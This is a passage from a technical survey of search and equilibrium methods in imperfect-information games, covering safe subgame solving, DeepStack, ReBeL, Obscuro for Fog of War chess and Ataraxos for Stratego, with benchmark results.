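|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 0.1 s | 49% | 49% |
| Goofspiel, 13 cards | 1 s | 30% | 34% |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 0.1 s | 53% | 54% |
| Liar's Dice, two dice each | 1 s | 38% | 37% |
| Liar's Dice, two dice each | 5 s | 53% | 50% |

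In six-card Goofspiel, OOS was competitive from either seat, while information-set search was much weaker in the second. OOS didn't exploit that weakness because it is designed to approach an equilibrium strategy whoever the opponent is. Thirteen-card Goofspiel has about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ possible endings, and one second of search was far too little for OOS. Five seconds raised its share against UCT to only 35%. In the larger Liar's Dice, OOS recovered with more time but also with a higher exploration setting, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement.

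OOS did worst in poker. In a small version of the game, it lost 0.4 to 0.5 chips per hand at 0.1 seconds per move. In a larger version, with one second per move, it lost about two chips per hand in the first seat and roughly tied in the second seat. OOS is therefore worth using when it has time to get close to equilibrium, but in a large game with a second per move, a method with no guarantee may win more matches.

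### Decisions that fit different equilibria

*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) identifies a gap in the guarantee for OOS. The program runs a separate search at each decision, and each search may approach a different equilibrium.

In the game Coordinated Matching Pennies, the first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A public chance event then decides whether the second player answers in situation 1 or situation 2. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The first player can't exploit the second if the second player's probability of heads, averaged over the two situations, is one half. The second player can achieve this by choosing heads in situation 1 and tails in situation 2, or by mixing evenly in both, and both strategies are equilibrium strategies. A program that combines them by choosing heads in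 situation 1 and mixing evenly in situation 2 chooses heads three quarters of the time, and an opponent who always chooses heads wins an average of 0.5 per game from it.

To see whether this could affect OOS, the researchers steered separate runs of Monte Carlo CFR towards each situation. The strategy from each run had an exploitability of only about 0.001, but the combined strategy, which OOS would play, had an exploitability of 0.17 even after a million iterations. They had set the starting regrets to make the runs tend towards different equilibria, so this figure shows that the problem is possible, not how large it usually is. They found a similar discrepancy in Kuhn poker.

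An online algorithm is ε-sound if its expected average result over any number of matches, against any opponent, is at least as good as that of a fixed ε-equilibrium strategy. An algorithm meets this standard if all its decisions follow a single equilibrium settled before play begins, even if the program never writes that equilibrium down. There is no such guarantee if each decision merely fits some equilibrium, because the equilibrium may differ from one decision to the next.

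A program can also settle on an equilibrium during play. Suppose it answers heads in whichever situation comes up first and tails in the other, then always repeats those answers. An opponent who knows this wins the first match by choosing heads. The program is still safe in the long run, because its average loss from this shrinks in proportion to one over the number of matches. But a tester who queried the program once in each situation would get an equilibrium strategy and report an exploitability of zero, missing the certain loss in the first match. Exploitability calculated from separate searches is therefore reliable only if the program's answers don't depend on earlier matches.

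### Why the opponent's past play cannot be fixed

Before play, a program can compute a strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, it can then recompute only the subgame, the part that the match has reached, instead of sampling the whole game. The subgame has to include every history consistent with what both players have openly observed. Together, these histories form the public state.

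In an example from Brown and colleagues, each of two players rolls two dice and shows only one. From a player's view there are six possible positions, one for each value of the opponent's hidden die. But the opponent doesn't know the player's hidden die either, so the public state contains 36 histories. Leaving out the player's other possible rolls would wrongly assume that the opponent knows the real one.

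The obvious way to solve a subgame, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that both players followed the blueprint up to this point, calculate the probability of each history, and look for the best strategy from there. This can fail even if the blueprint is perfect, because several replies can look equally good given the correct belief, as in branch B, and the solver may pick one that the opponent can exploit.

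*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* measured this failure in Leduc poker. The researchers started with an almost exact equilibrium, threw away the strategy for the second betting round and tried to rebuild it. With unsafe solving, exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand, however long the solver ran.

### Building a gadget game

The same paper solves the problem by letting the opponent reconsider how they reached the subgame. It adds extra choices for the opponent at the start, and the result is called a gadget game. Kubicek and colleagues illustrate it with their version of Matching Pennies, in which a match on heads earns player one 1 and a match on tails earns 2. Suppose player one's blueprint answers heads half the time. The gadget game for player one works as follows:

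1. For each information set in which the opponent could enter the subgame, calculate the best result the opponent can get against the blueprint. Player two gets −½ after choosing heads and −1 after choosing tails.
2. Let chance pick one of the histories in the public state. Weight each history by the probability of the moves by chance and player one, but leave out the opponent's moves. Player one hasn't moved yet, so heads and tails get equal weight.
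3. Show the opponent which of their information sets they are in, and let them either end the game with the payoff from step 1 or enter the subgame.
4. If the opponent enters, continue under the rules of the original game.
5. Solve the gadget game with CFR or another method. Use player one's strategy and discard the opponent's.

If player one answered heads 60% of the time, player two would enter with tails and lose 0.8 instead of 1. If player one answered heads 40% of the time, player two would enter with heads and lose 0.4 instead of 0.5. Only an even mix gives player two no reason to enter, so solving the gadget game returns the blueprint.

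Unsafe solving gives no such protection. Even with the correct belief about player two, it may return "always heads", which guarantees player one nothing.

The gadget game also prevents the conflict in Coordinated Matching Pennies. The payoffs for ending the game come from a single blueprint, and in each situation the opponent does better by entering unless the player chooses heads with the same probability as the blueprint.

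### What the theorem guarantees

If a player replaces the blueprint in a subgame with their strategy from an equilibrium of the gadget game, their exploitability does not rise. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* proves this for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall.

In the gadget game, the opponent can always take the guaranteed payoff, so they get at least that much. The player can always use the blueprint, so in equilibrium the opponent gets no more than the guaranteed payoff. Entering the subgame from any information set is therefore worth no more to the opponent than it was against the blueprint. At each earlier decision, the opponent's best-response value is the highest of the values that follow, and at each earlier chance event it is their average. If none of those values has gone up, the value of the whole game to the opponent hasn't gone up either.

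The proof needs the complete public state, accurate best-response values and an exact solution of the gadget game. With approximate calculations, exploitability can rise by at most

$$(N-1)\,\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_R,$$

where $N$ is the number of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, $\varepsilon_S$ is the largest error in their values and $\varepsilon_R$ is the exploitability of the solution within the gadget game. In Texas hold'em, an opponent can have up to 1,326 hands, so in the worst case a small error in the values matters far more than an equally small error in the solution.

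In the Leduc experiment, the gadget game removed the plateau, and exploitability kept falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each run took only about 0.1% longer than unsafe solving. The researchers also tried to improve a poor blueprint that treated some different hands as identical and had an exploitability of 0.382 chips per hand. After 2,000 iterations, the gadget game reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. Unsafe solving did win about 0.004 chips per hand more against the original blueprint, because its assumption about the opponent was correct in those matches.

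If a program solves subgames repeatedly during a match, it has to build each new gadget game using values and probabilities from the strategy that the previous gadget game produced. Going back to the original blueprint each time would lose the guarantee.

### Improving on the blueprint

The even mix in Matching Pennies guarantees player one ½, 1/6 less than the equilibrium strategy guarantees. The gadget game preserves this guarantee but doesn't improve it. If player two's payoffs for ending the game were both −2/3, as in equilibrium, the only safe strategy would be to play heads two thirds of the time. Choosing better payoffs for the gadget game can therefore produce a better strategy.

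*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* compares several ways to improve on a blueprint in Coin Toss, where player one can sell the coin or let player two guess how it landed. Player two's blueprint sometimes forfeits, which pays player one \$1. The game's value is zero, so the last column also gives player two's exploitability.

| Method | Player two's strategy | Player one's best average result |
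|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Heads ½, tails ¼, forfeit ¼ | \$0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | Always heads | \$0.75 |
| Gadget game | May be the blueprint again | At most \$0.50 |
| Maxmargin | Heads ⅝, tails ⅜ | \$0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Heads ½, tails ½ | \$0.25 |
| Gadget game with equilibrium payoffs | Heads ¼, tails ¾ | \$0 |

Maxmargin lowers the opponent's value in each of their information sets and makes the smallest reduction as large as possible. Reach-Maxmargin also accounts for what the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. Against the blueprint, player one with heads earns \$0.50 by selling and \$0 on average by playing on. Player two can therefore let the value of playing on with heads rise by up to \$0.50 and concentrate on tails. If the opponent's choice could lead to several subgames, those subgames have to share this allowance, because otherwise the combined increase could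 make playing on more profitable than selling.

The same paper tested these methods in three simplified versions of no-limit Texas hold'em. The blueprints grouped similar hands, while the subgame solvers treated every hand separately. Exploitability is in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Method | Small flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
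| Blueprint | 88.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 14.7 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Gadget game | 60.2 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 29.9 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Reach with estimated payoffs | 10.2 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving worked well in two of these games but made the blueprint almost ten times as exploitable in the third. In a full-size game, calculating exploitability takes too much computation, so the user would not know which of these had happened.

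The last method replaces the exact payoffs for ending the gadget game with estimates of what the opponent would get in equilibrium. Even a poor blueprint can supply good estimates. In one flop game, an opponent could win 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the first-player strategy produced by an abstraction 0.02% of the full size, yet the same abstraction estimated the second player's expected winnings at 35, close to the true figure of 37. The method also treats the estimates as uncertain, so it doesn't give up a large gain in one place to avoid a tiny loss in another. It no longer guarantees that exploitability won't rise above the blueprint's. With Maxmargin, however, exploitability exceeds the lowest level that solving the subgames could achieve by at most twice the largest estimation error.

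Kubicek and colleagues recently applied gadget games to strategies stored in neural networks, using a small temporary network for the opponent's choice to enter or stop. In small games, the method greatly improved weak blueprints but made the strongest ones for Goofspiel and Leduc slightly more exploitable, because of sampling noise and errors in the estimated payoffs. In larger games, unsafe solving often won more against the blueprint than the gadget game did. As in Leduc, the opponent in this test follows the strategy that unsafe solving assumes, so the result doesn't show which method is safer against other opponents.

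### Libratus and unexpected bets

A no-limit poker blueprint can include only a few of the possible bet sizes. If an opponent bets \$101 and the blueprint covers only \$100, the older solution was to treat the bet as \$100. Nested subgame solving adds the actual bet to the game, solves a new subgame from there, and repeats this whenever the opponent makes another bet that isn't covered.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* tested this by letting one player bet three quarters of the pot when the other's blueprint covered only bets of half the pot and the full pot. The second player's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a leading method for converting bets to known sizes, and 119 with nested Reach-Maxmargin solving.

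Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm used these techniques to build Libratus, which computed a blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR and used nested solving from the third betting round on. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top specialists over 20 days. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, with 99.98% statistical significance. Li and Huang note that Libratus used a supercomputer during play, whereas their own program for solving poker positions runs on a single desktop machine.

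### Continual re-solving

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) removed the need for a blueprint. The poker program solves the game again at every decision, plays one move and discards the strategy. Between decisions, it keeps only its own range, which is the probability of each hand it could hold, and a list of the opponent's expected payoff with each hand they might hold. For example, if player two in Kuhn poker always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack, their range after betting is 75% king and 25% jack.

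After its own move, the program updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with those from the solution it has just computed. After a new public card, it removes impossible hands from its range and uses the opponent's values computed for that card. After the opponent's move, it leaves both the range and the values unchanged.

This last rule works because the stored values only need to limit what the opponent can gain. Each hand's value before the opponent bets already accounts for the best available action, so betting cannot be worth more. The opponent could have earned the stored value by choosing that action, so the program can safely offer that value as the guaranteed payoff in the next gadget game. The program never has to estimate the opponent's range or convert an unusual bet to a familiar one.

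According to Šustr and colleagues, continual re-solving is sound because it repeatedly reconstructs parts of a single approximate equilibrium without storing the whole equilibrium.

Bookkeeping is fairly simple in poker because everyone sees every action after the deal. In phantom games, a player may not know how many illegal moves the opponent has tried. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, extended continual resolving to such games, using Monte Carlo CFR as the solver. Their version starts its samples at the current public state, so it avoids the growing memory use of OOS, and its exploitability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But later searches rely on values from early ones, so the method does poorly in games where it can't estimate those values quickly.

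### What a search needs at its depth limit

Continual re-solving is still impractical early in a large game if each search has to reach the end. A chess program stops searching after some number of moves and estimates the position's value. But with hidden information, the value of a public state depends on both players' ranges, and these change in every CFR iteration.

Even for fixed ranges, the search needs a separate value for each possible hidden move, not a single number. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes for scissors, the position is worth −1 to a first player who always chooses rock. That shows that rock is a bad choice, but not what to choose instead. Against paper, the best reply to rock, the separate values are −1 for rock, 0 for paper and 2 for scissors. CFR can then increase the probability of scissors, get new values and continue until it approaches the equilibrium mix.

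A value function for poker therefore takes the public state and both ranges as inputs, and returns one value for every hand each player might hold. Garrido-Merchán explains that other inputs don't work because the public history alone doesn't determine a value, and a network given a player's actual card evaluates a position that the opponent can't respond to.

CFR-D, an earlier algorithm from the 2013 paper that introduced the gadget game, shows that the search needs only these values. In each iteration, it updates the early part of the game with CFR, solves every subgame below it for the current ranges, passes the values up and discards the subgame strategies. By the paper's estimate, this would cut the memory needed for two-player limit Texas hold'em from over 200 terabytes to less than 16 gigabytes. But solving every subgame in every iteration is very slow. With CFR as the subgame solver,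 halving the error takes about sixteen times as much work, compared with four times for ordinary CFR.

DeepStack uses neural networks to predict the values instead of solving the subgames. To train them, Moravčík and colleagues solved ten million random poker situations with four public cards and one million with three, using random ranges and pot sizes. Looking four actions ahead reduces the search from 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷, and considering only a few bet sizes reduces it further to about 10⁷. DeepStack could then solve a position in under five seconds on one graphics card.

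They proved that if the network's error is below ε and each search uses $T$ iterations, exploitability is less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the game. This bound doesn't apply to DeepStack as it actually played, because restricting the bet sizes breaks the proof's assumptions. The network's error also matters, and *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) warns that wrong predictions could make the strategy highly exploitable.

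DeepStack beat professional players by a statistically significant margin in a study of 44,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues also found DeepStack much harder to exploit than earlier programs based on abstraction. A simple search for weaknesses could beat four of those earlier programs by more than three big blinds per hand, about four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

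### ReBeL and Student of Games

Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's training to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, since most random positions never arise in real play. Their program, ReBeL, learns from positions it reaches by playing against itself. It solves a depth-limited subgame with its current value network, adds the resulting hand values to its training data, moves to a position at the edge of that subgame, and repeats.

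ReBeL treats each public belief state, meaning a public state together with both players' ranges, as a position. If each player holds one of 52 cards, the ranges take 104 probabilities, and a complete plan for one move with three options takes another 156. Searching over all such plans would be impractical, so ReBeL runs a CFR-like method on the original game and uses the network only at the depth limit, to estimate the value of each hand. Brown and colleagues proved that these hand values give the slope of the position's overall value, meaning how that value changes as a hand becomes more likely.

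ReBeL provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In games without hidden information, it becomes similar to AlphaZero. It beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by a statistically significant margin, with far less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs. It also approached an equilibrium in Liar's Dice.

Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program, avoids a value network by letting each player choose among several blueprint strategies at the depth limit. The blueprints must already be good, and the search takes more computation as their number grows.

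ReBeL's analysis assumes a search tree of fixed size, whereas MCTS adds positions where they seem most useful. *Student of Games* (2021) combines this selective growth with continual re-solving. Its search method, growing-tree CFR, starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on it, using a network's hand values at the edge, and simulating play to decide where to add positions. The program can therefore look further ahead along likely lines without expanding every line to the same depth.

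The same algorithm learned chess, Go, no-limit Texas hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player who is usually hidden. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available poker program at the time, and the best existing program for Scotland Yard. It also played chess and Go well, though not as well as AlphaZero.

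## Search when the hidden possibilities cannot be listed

Gadget games and continual re-solving keep their guarantee only if the search includes every history in the public state. In two-player Texas hold'em, one player can hold any of 1,326 hands and the other any of the remaining 1,225. That makes about 1.6 million combinations, few enough for a program to store. In Fog of War chess and the board game Stratego, the public state is far too large to list, yet programs now beat the best human players at both. They search only a small part of the public state, without a proof that their play is hard to exploit.

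### How the possibilities multiply

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, estimate how large the public state can get. They consider positions where all 16 pawns block each other and both players have rearranged their other pieces behind them. Each side can arrange those pieces in about 2 × 10⁹ ways, so a player who sees none of the opponent's pieces has that many positions to consider. The public state also has to include the player's own possible arrangements, which brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

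Players rarely face this much uncertainty, because they make moves to gain information. Over 1,000 games, Zhang and Sandholm's program had to consider only about 17,000 positions on average. A safe search would still have to cover many more, because in each of those positions the opponent would consider other positions possible, and in each of those the player would consider still others. The search has to follow this chain to its end, since the best strategy in one position can depend on the strategy in the next. Zhang and Sandholm call all the positions connected this way the common-knowledge set. They show two positions, each reached after two moves by each side, that look unrelated but are connected by a chain of nine steps.

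In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, most of which the opponent can identify only by fighting them. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements at over 10³³. Before the first move, any arrangement can face any other, so the public state contains more than 10⁶⁶ histories.

### Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, Obscuro, lists every position consistent with its own observations, usually no more than a million. It searches only a few hundred of them. On each move it works as follows:

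1. Start from the tree left over from the previous search. If it contains fewer than 256 of the currently possible positions, add others at random.
2. Keep the positions that Obscuro considers possible, and those the opponent would consider possible in any of them. Drop everything further along the chain.
3. Build a gadget game from what remains and run predictive CFR+ on it.
4. At the same time, add new positions to the tree. The chess program Stockfish evaluates each one as if both players could see the board.
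5. When time runs out, choose from at most three of the most probable moves.

Step 4 is a variant of growing-tree CFR. In the original method, both players explore while the search selects where to expand the tree. In Obscuro, one player explores, using an exploration bonus similar to UCT's, while the other follows its current strategy, and the two then swap roles. The search therefore spends less time on positions that neither player would try to reach. Zhang and Sandholm proved that if this procedure runs on the whole game for long enough, its average strategies still approach an equilibrium.

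Obscuro plays the latest strategy from predictive CFR+ instead of the average. This is risky because the latest strategy can fail to converge even in small games. Zhang and Sandholm found that this strategy was typically within about half a pawn of equilibrium in the tree Obscuro had built, which is small compared with the value of a win.

### What dropping positions can cost

Kuhn poker is small enough to show the risk in step 2. Suppose player one looks at their card, keeps only the deals that step 2 allows, and solves the reduced game exactly. If player one holds the queen, they keep the two possible deals, queen against jack and queen against king. They also keep king against jack and jack against king, because player two, seeing only their own card, would consider those deals possible. They drop the two deals in which player two holds the queen.

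Solving the three reduced games, one for each card, gives the following strategy.

| Player one's card | Solution of the reduced game |
|---|---|
| Jack | Bet one time in three, otherwise check and fold |
| Queen | Check, then call a bet one time in three |
| King | Always bet |

Each row is part of some equilibrium of the full game, but together the rows don't form one. If player one always bets with the king, they have to call with the queen two times in three. Here they call less often, so when player two holds the jack and player one checks, player two knows player one has the queen and can profitably bluff every time. The combined strategy has an exploitability of 1/9 of a chip per hand, as much as never bluffing costs player two.

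Obscuro reduces this risk by carrying over its strategy from one move to the next, which helps keep its decisions consistent. But Zhang and Sandholm concede that the method has no worst-case safety guarantee, and that a search with its predecessor could make a strategy worse. They argue that the search should usually help, because the strategy it replaces comes from a shallow search and is often poor. They rejected a safe alternative because it would keep play too close to that poor strategy.

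Obscuro departs from the theory in other ways. Its gadget game uses the opponent's estimated payoff against the current strategy rather than the payoff from a best response. Obscuro also assumes that the opponent can see everything in the positions it adds at random. Using Stockfish at the edge of the tree brings back some of determinization's error, because Stockfish assigns no value to hiding a piece or finding one.

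### Obscuro's results

Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, counting a draw as half a win. It then won 97 of 100 completed games against people with a range of ratings, and beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4. It ran on a six-core desktop computer for the human matches.

Zhang and Sandholm also matched Obscuro against versions of itself that each lacked one feature. Limiting the number of moves it mixes between made the largest difference, and Obscuro scored 70.2% against the version without that limit. The low probabilities in an unfinished calculation are often noise, so acting on them can lead to bad moves. Some randomness is still necessary, because an opponent who could predict every move would effectively see the whole board. One-sided exploration made less difference, and Obscuro scored 53.3% against the version without it.

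The quality of Stockfish's evaluations also mattered. Using a simple formula based on material and visible squares instead, the program lost heavily to the full version. It still scored 55% against the earlier program, so the new search methods help even without a strong evaluation function. None of these matches measures exploitability, although the top-ranked player had a night between the two halves of the match to study the first ten games.

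### A network in place of regret tables

Even Obscuro's first step, listing the positions it could be in, is infeasible in Stratego. Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues built, stores its strategy in a neural network and learns by playing against itself. It uses a policy gradient, which makes moves more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones. It keeps no table of regrets and does not average its past strategies.

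Simple versions of this approach run into the same problem as Hedge, whose latest strategies circle the equilibrium or drift away from it. Ataraxos deals with this by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, sometimes called a magnet. The underlying rule is magnetic mirror descent, which comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. If $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, the new strategy is

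$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{old}})\Bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is the reference strategy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets the resistance to sudden change. The solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \bigl[e^{q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)^{\beta}\bigr]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

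With $\alpha = 0$, this is one round of Hedge with step size $1/\beta$. A positive $\alpha$ also slightly shrinks the influence of old payoffs each round, which counteracts the drift.

The Matching Pennies variant, in which a match on tails pays double, shows why $\alpha$ and the step size have to shrink together. Suppose the reference strategy is an even mix. For strategies close to the altered game's equilibrium, the table gives the change per round in their distance from it.

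| $\alpha$ | Step size $1/\beta$ | Target: heads for player one, player two | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 66.7%, 66.7% | grows by 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 64.1%, 68.6% | shrinks by 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 66.4%, 66.9% | grows by 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 66.4%, 66.9% | shrinks by 0.01% |

A weaker pull toward the reference strategy brings the target closer to the true equilibrium but requires smaller steps. The reference strategy picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Ataraxos starts with a strong pull and large steps and reduces both during training. For the network that chooses moves, the strength of the pull, $\alpha$, falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, and the learning rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the pull too quickly made the network's play too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit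 and left it unable to learn much more.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) proved that magnetic mirror descent approaches the equilibrium of the altered game at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. In experiments with the strategy stored in a table, it was competitive with CFR. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that regularised policy gradients reach an approximate equilibrium of the original game in time polynomial in the number of states.

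A bound that grows with the number of states is no use in Stratego, and it doesn't account for errors in a neural network. In CFR, the recorded regrets give an upper limit on how exploitable the average strategy can be, but Ataraxos has no comparable figure.

### Search as one more update

A self-play update changes the strategy at every decision in the game, but a program in the middle of a match needs to compute only the part of the update that applies to the decision it faces. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) developed search algorithms from this idea as an alternative to searching over public belief states. The algorithms outperformed the best public-belief-state methods in the cooperative card game Hanabi, and reduced approximate exploitability in small versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

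Because the search doesn't solve a subgame, it has no need of the public state. It needs only likely examples of the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos gets these from a second network, which learns from self-play games to predict the pieces one at a time. On each move it then does the following:

1. Sample possible sets of hidden pieces from the second network.
2. For every legal move, play on from these positions for 40 moves, with the main network choosing for both sides after the first move. Use about 1,000 such continuations in total.
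3. Average the network's predicted results at the end of the continuations to estimate the value $q$ of each legal move.
4. Apply the update formula once, with $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$, and choose a move at random from the new strategy.

Suppose there are two moves, and both the network and the reference strategy give them equal probability. If the search values one of them 0.02 higher, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the update raises that move's probability to 71%. Without the pull towards the network's strategy, the same difference would raise it to more than 99.99%.

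That pull turned out to be essential. Sokota and colleagues measured the playing strength of several versions.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the opponent has played at random | 2,148 |
| Search with no pull towards the reference strategy | 2,174 |
| Search with no pull towards the network's strategy | 1,733 |

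In the last version, the search finds moves that work against the network's policy but fail against other opponents. Unsafe subgame solving fails in much the same way. The full search mostly avoids this problem by always staying close to the network's policy. It also applies the same rule to the same network at every decision, so apart from sampling noise, its decisions belong to one strategy, unlike the three reduced solutions in Kuhn poker.

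### Ataraxos against the best Stratego player

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

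Ataraxos's main networks trained for one week on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), and the network that predicts hidden pieces trained for four days on 4 GPUs. All of this cost less than \$8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, cost between \$3 million and \$4.5 million to train. Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many self-play games, so faster software and cheaper hardware don't explain the whole difference in cost.

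The match is better evidence of robustness than a series against opponents who don't know what they are facing. But one person playing 20 games is a much weaker test than a program that can play millions against a fixed strategy. In Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces each, Niemeijer won 21 of 50 games against the network without search and 14 of 50 against the version with search. Good players win some games by luck when both sides have to take risks, so the network's losses don't necessarily reveal a flaw.

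### Training for longer during play

Sokota and colleagues point out that a search that imitates a single update can improve the strategy only so much, however many continuations it samples. Kubicek and colleagues instead continue training the network on the current subgame for as long as time allows. They represent the gadget game implicitly, without ever building its tree:

1. A belief network generates a sequence of moves that leads to one possible state of the subgame.
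2. A temporary network gives the probability that the opponent would enter the subgame.
3. The main network plays the game out from that state, and the result updates both networks. The program scales the main network's update by the probability of entering.

Self-play data reflects the opponent's probability of making the moves that led to each state. A gadget game's starting probabilities leave this out, so the researchers divide by it when they train the belief network. They also keep training the belief network during play, because the likely states change as the strategy does. After each game, they discard the changes to the main network, since improvements for one subgame could make it play worse elsewhere.

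They also show that the penalty gives some protection without a gadget game, provided that the reference strategy stays fixed. Let the reference be the pair of strategies that the players had before the search, let ε be the sum of their exploitabilities, and let $\eta$ be the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the equilibrium of the altered game, the divergences of the two new strategies from the old ones add up to at most $\varepsilon/\eta$. Deviating from the old pair can gain the players at most ε in total, so it isn't worth paying a penalty larger than that. If $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, the exploitability of the new pair is at most

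$$\varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

This bound is loose. With $M = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the setting in the experiments, it allows the total exploitability of a pair of strategies to rise from 0.01 to 0.46, or from 0.0001 to 0.045. The bound assumes that training covers the whole game. If training covers only a subgame with fixed beliefs about the past, the bound holds within that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can rise further.

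In rock-paper-scissors and the Matching Pennies variant, a fixed reference strategy kept play close to equilibrium, as the theory predicts. When the reference changed along with the strategy, play gradually became an exploitable best response.

In larger games, Kubicek and colleagues tested their methods and the one-step update against opponents from separate training runs, which had spent the same extra time on ordinary training. All the longer methods did better than the one-step update in two sizes of Battleship and in ten-card Goofspiel, and the win rate in Battleship exceeded 80%. The one-step update gained little there. Because the opponents were ordinary trained networks, these results don't show that longer training would make Ataraxos harder to exploit.

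### Generals.io and self-play without search

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) goes further and uses no search at all. In Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid at the same time, see only the squares near their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The program learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the strategy. It played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

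The method still includes a bonus for randomness, which pulls the strategy towards an even mix. Adding a penalty for moving away from the previous strategy would turn it into magnetic mirror descent, but training was stable without one. Early in training, the researchers placed the two bases close together so that a beginner would sometimes win by accident, then gradually moved them apart.

After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public website and led all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Part of the network seems to track hidden information, although the program has no separate model of it. After the players had met but before the program had seen the enemy base, one component focused on the correct part of the map, or right next to it, on 79%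 of turns, compared with 12% expected from random guessing.

The version that played on the website used a running average of the network's parameters. From early in training onwards, this averaged network was stronger than the latest one in every comparison, by a mean of about 65 Elo points. Averaging the parameters may smooth out some of the same changes that CFR smooths out by averaging strategies. But the two kinds of averaging are not equivalent, so CFR's guarantee doesn't carry over.

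In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues tried three combinations of schedules for the step size and the randomness bonus and found little difference between them. Sokota and colleagues found that such schedules mattered a great deal in Stratego. The two findings are compatible, because Straka and colleagues ran each combination only once and both quantities fell in all three. Together, the findings suggest that reducing both quantities over time matters more than the exact shape of the schedule.

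### Less noise from random play

Policy gradients learn from sampled games, and in games with hidden information those samples stay noisy even when the players are very good. In chess, good players can settle on one move, so the randomness in self-play can fade. In ordinary Matching Pennies, an opponent at equilibrium keeps choosing heads half the time, so player one's choice of heads is worth 0 on average but scores +1 or −1 in each sample.

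Fan and Farina reduce this noise with a network that estimates the value of every action, including those the opponent might choose. When the opponent picks tails, the learner can subtract the estimated effect of that choice and recover a value close to 0. They proved that, with one setting of their method, the policy gradient stays correct on average even if the network's estimates are poor. They also proved that, with sufficiently accurate estimates, the noise is lower than in the standard method.

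In games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, this approach lowered it by more than 15% compared with other carefully tuned policy-gradient methods. It also won on average against the poker program Slumbot at two-player no-limit hold'em, without search during play. Hold'em has a public state that a program can list, so a player trained this way could still add safe re-solving, which isn't an option in Stratego.

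## When a two-player equilibrium is worth playing

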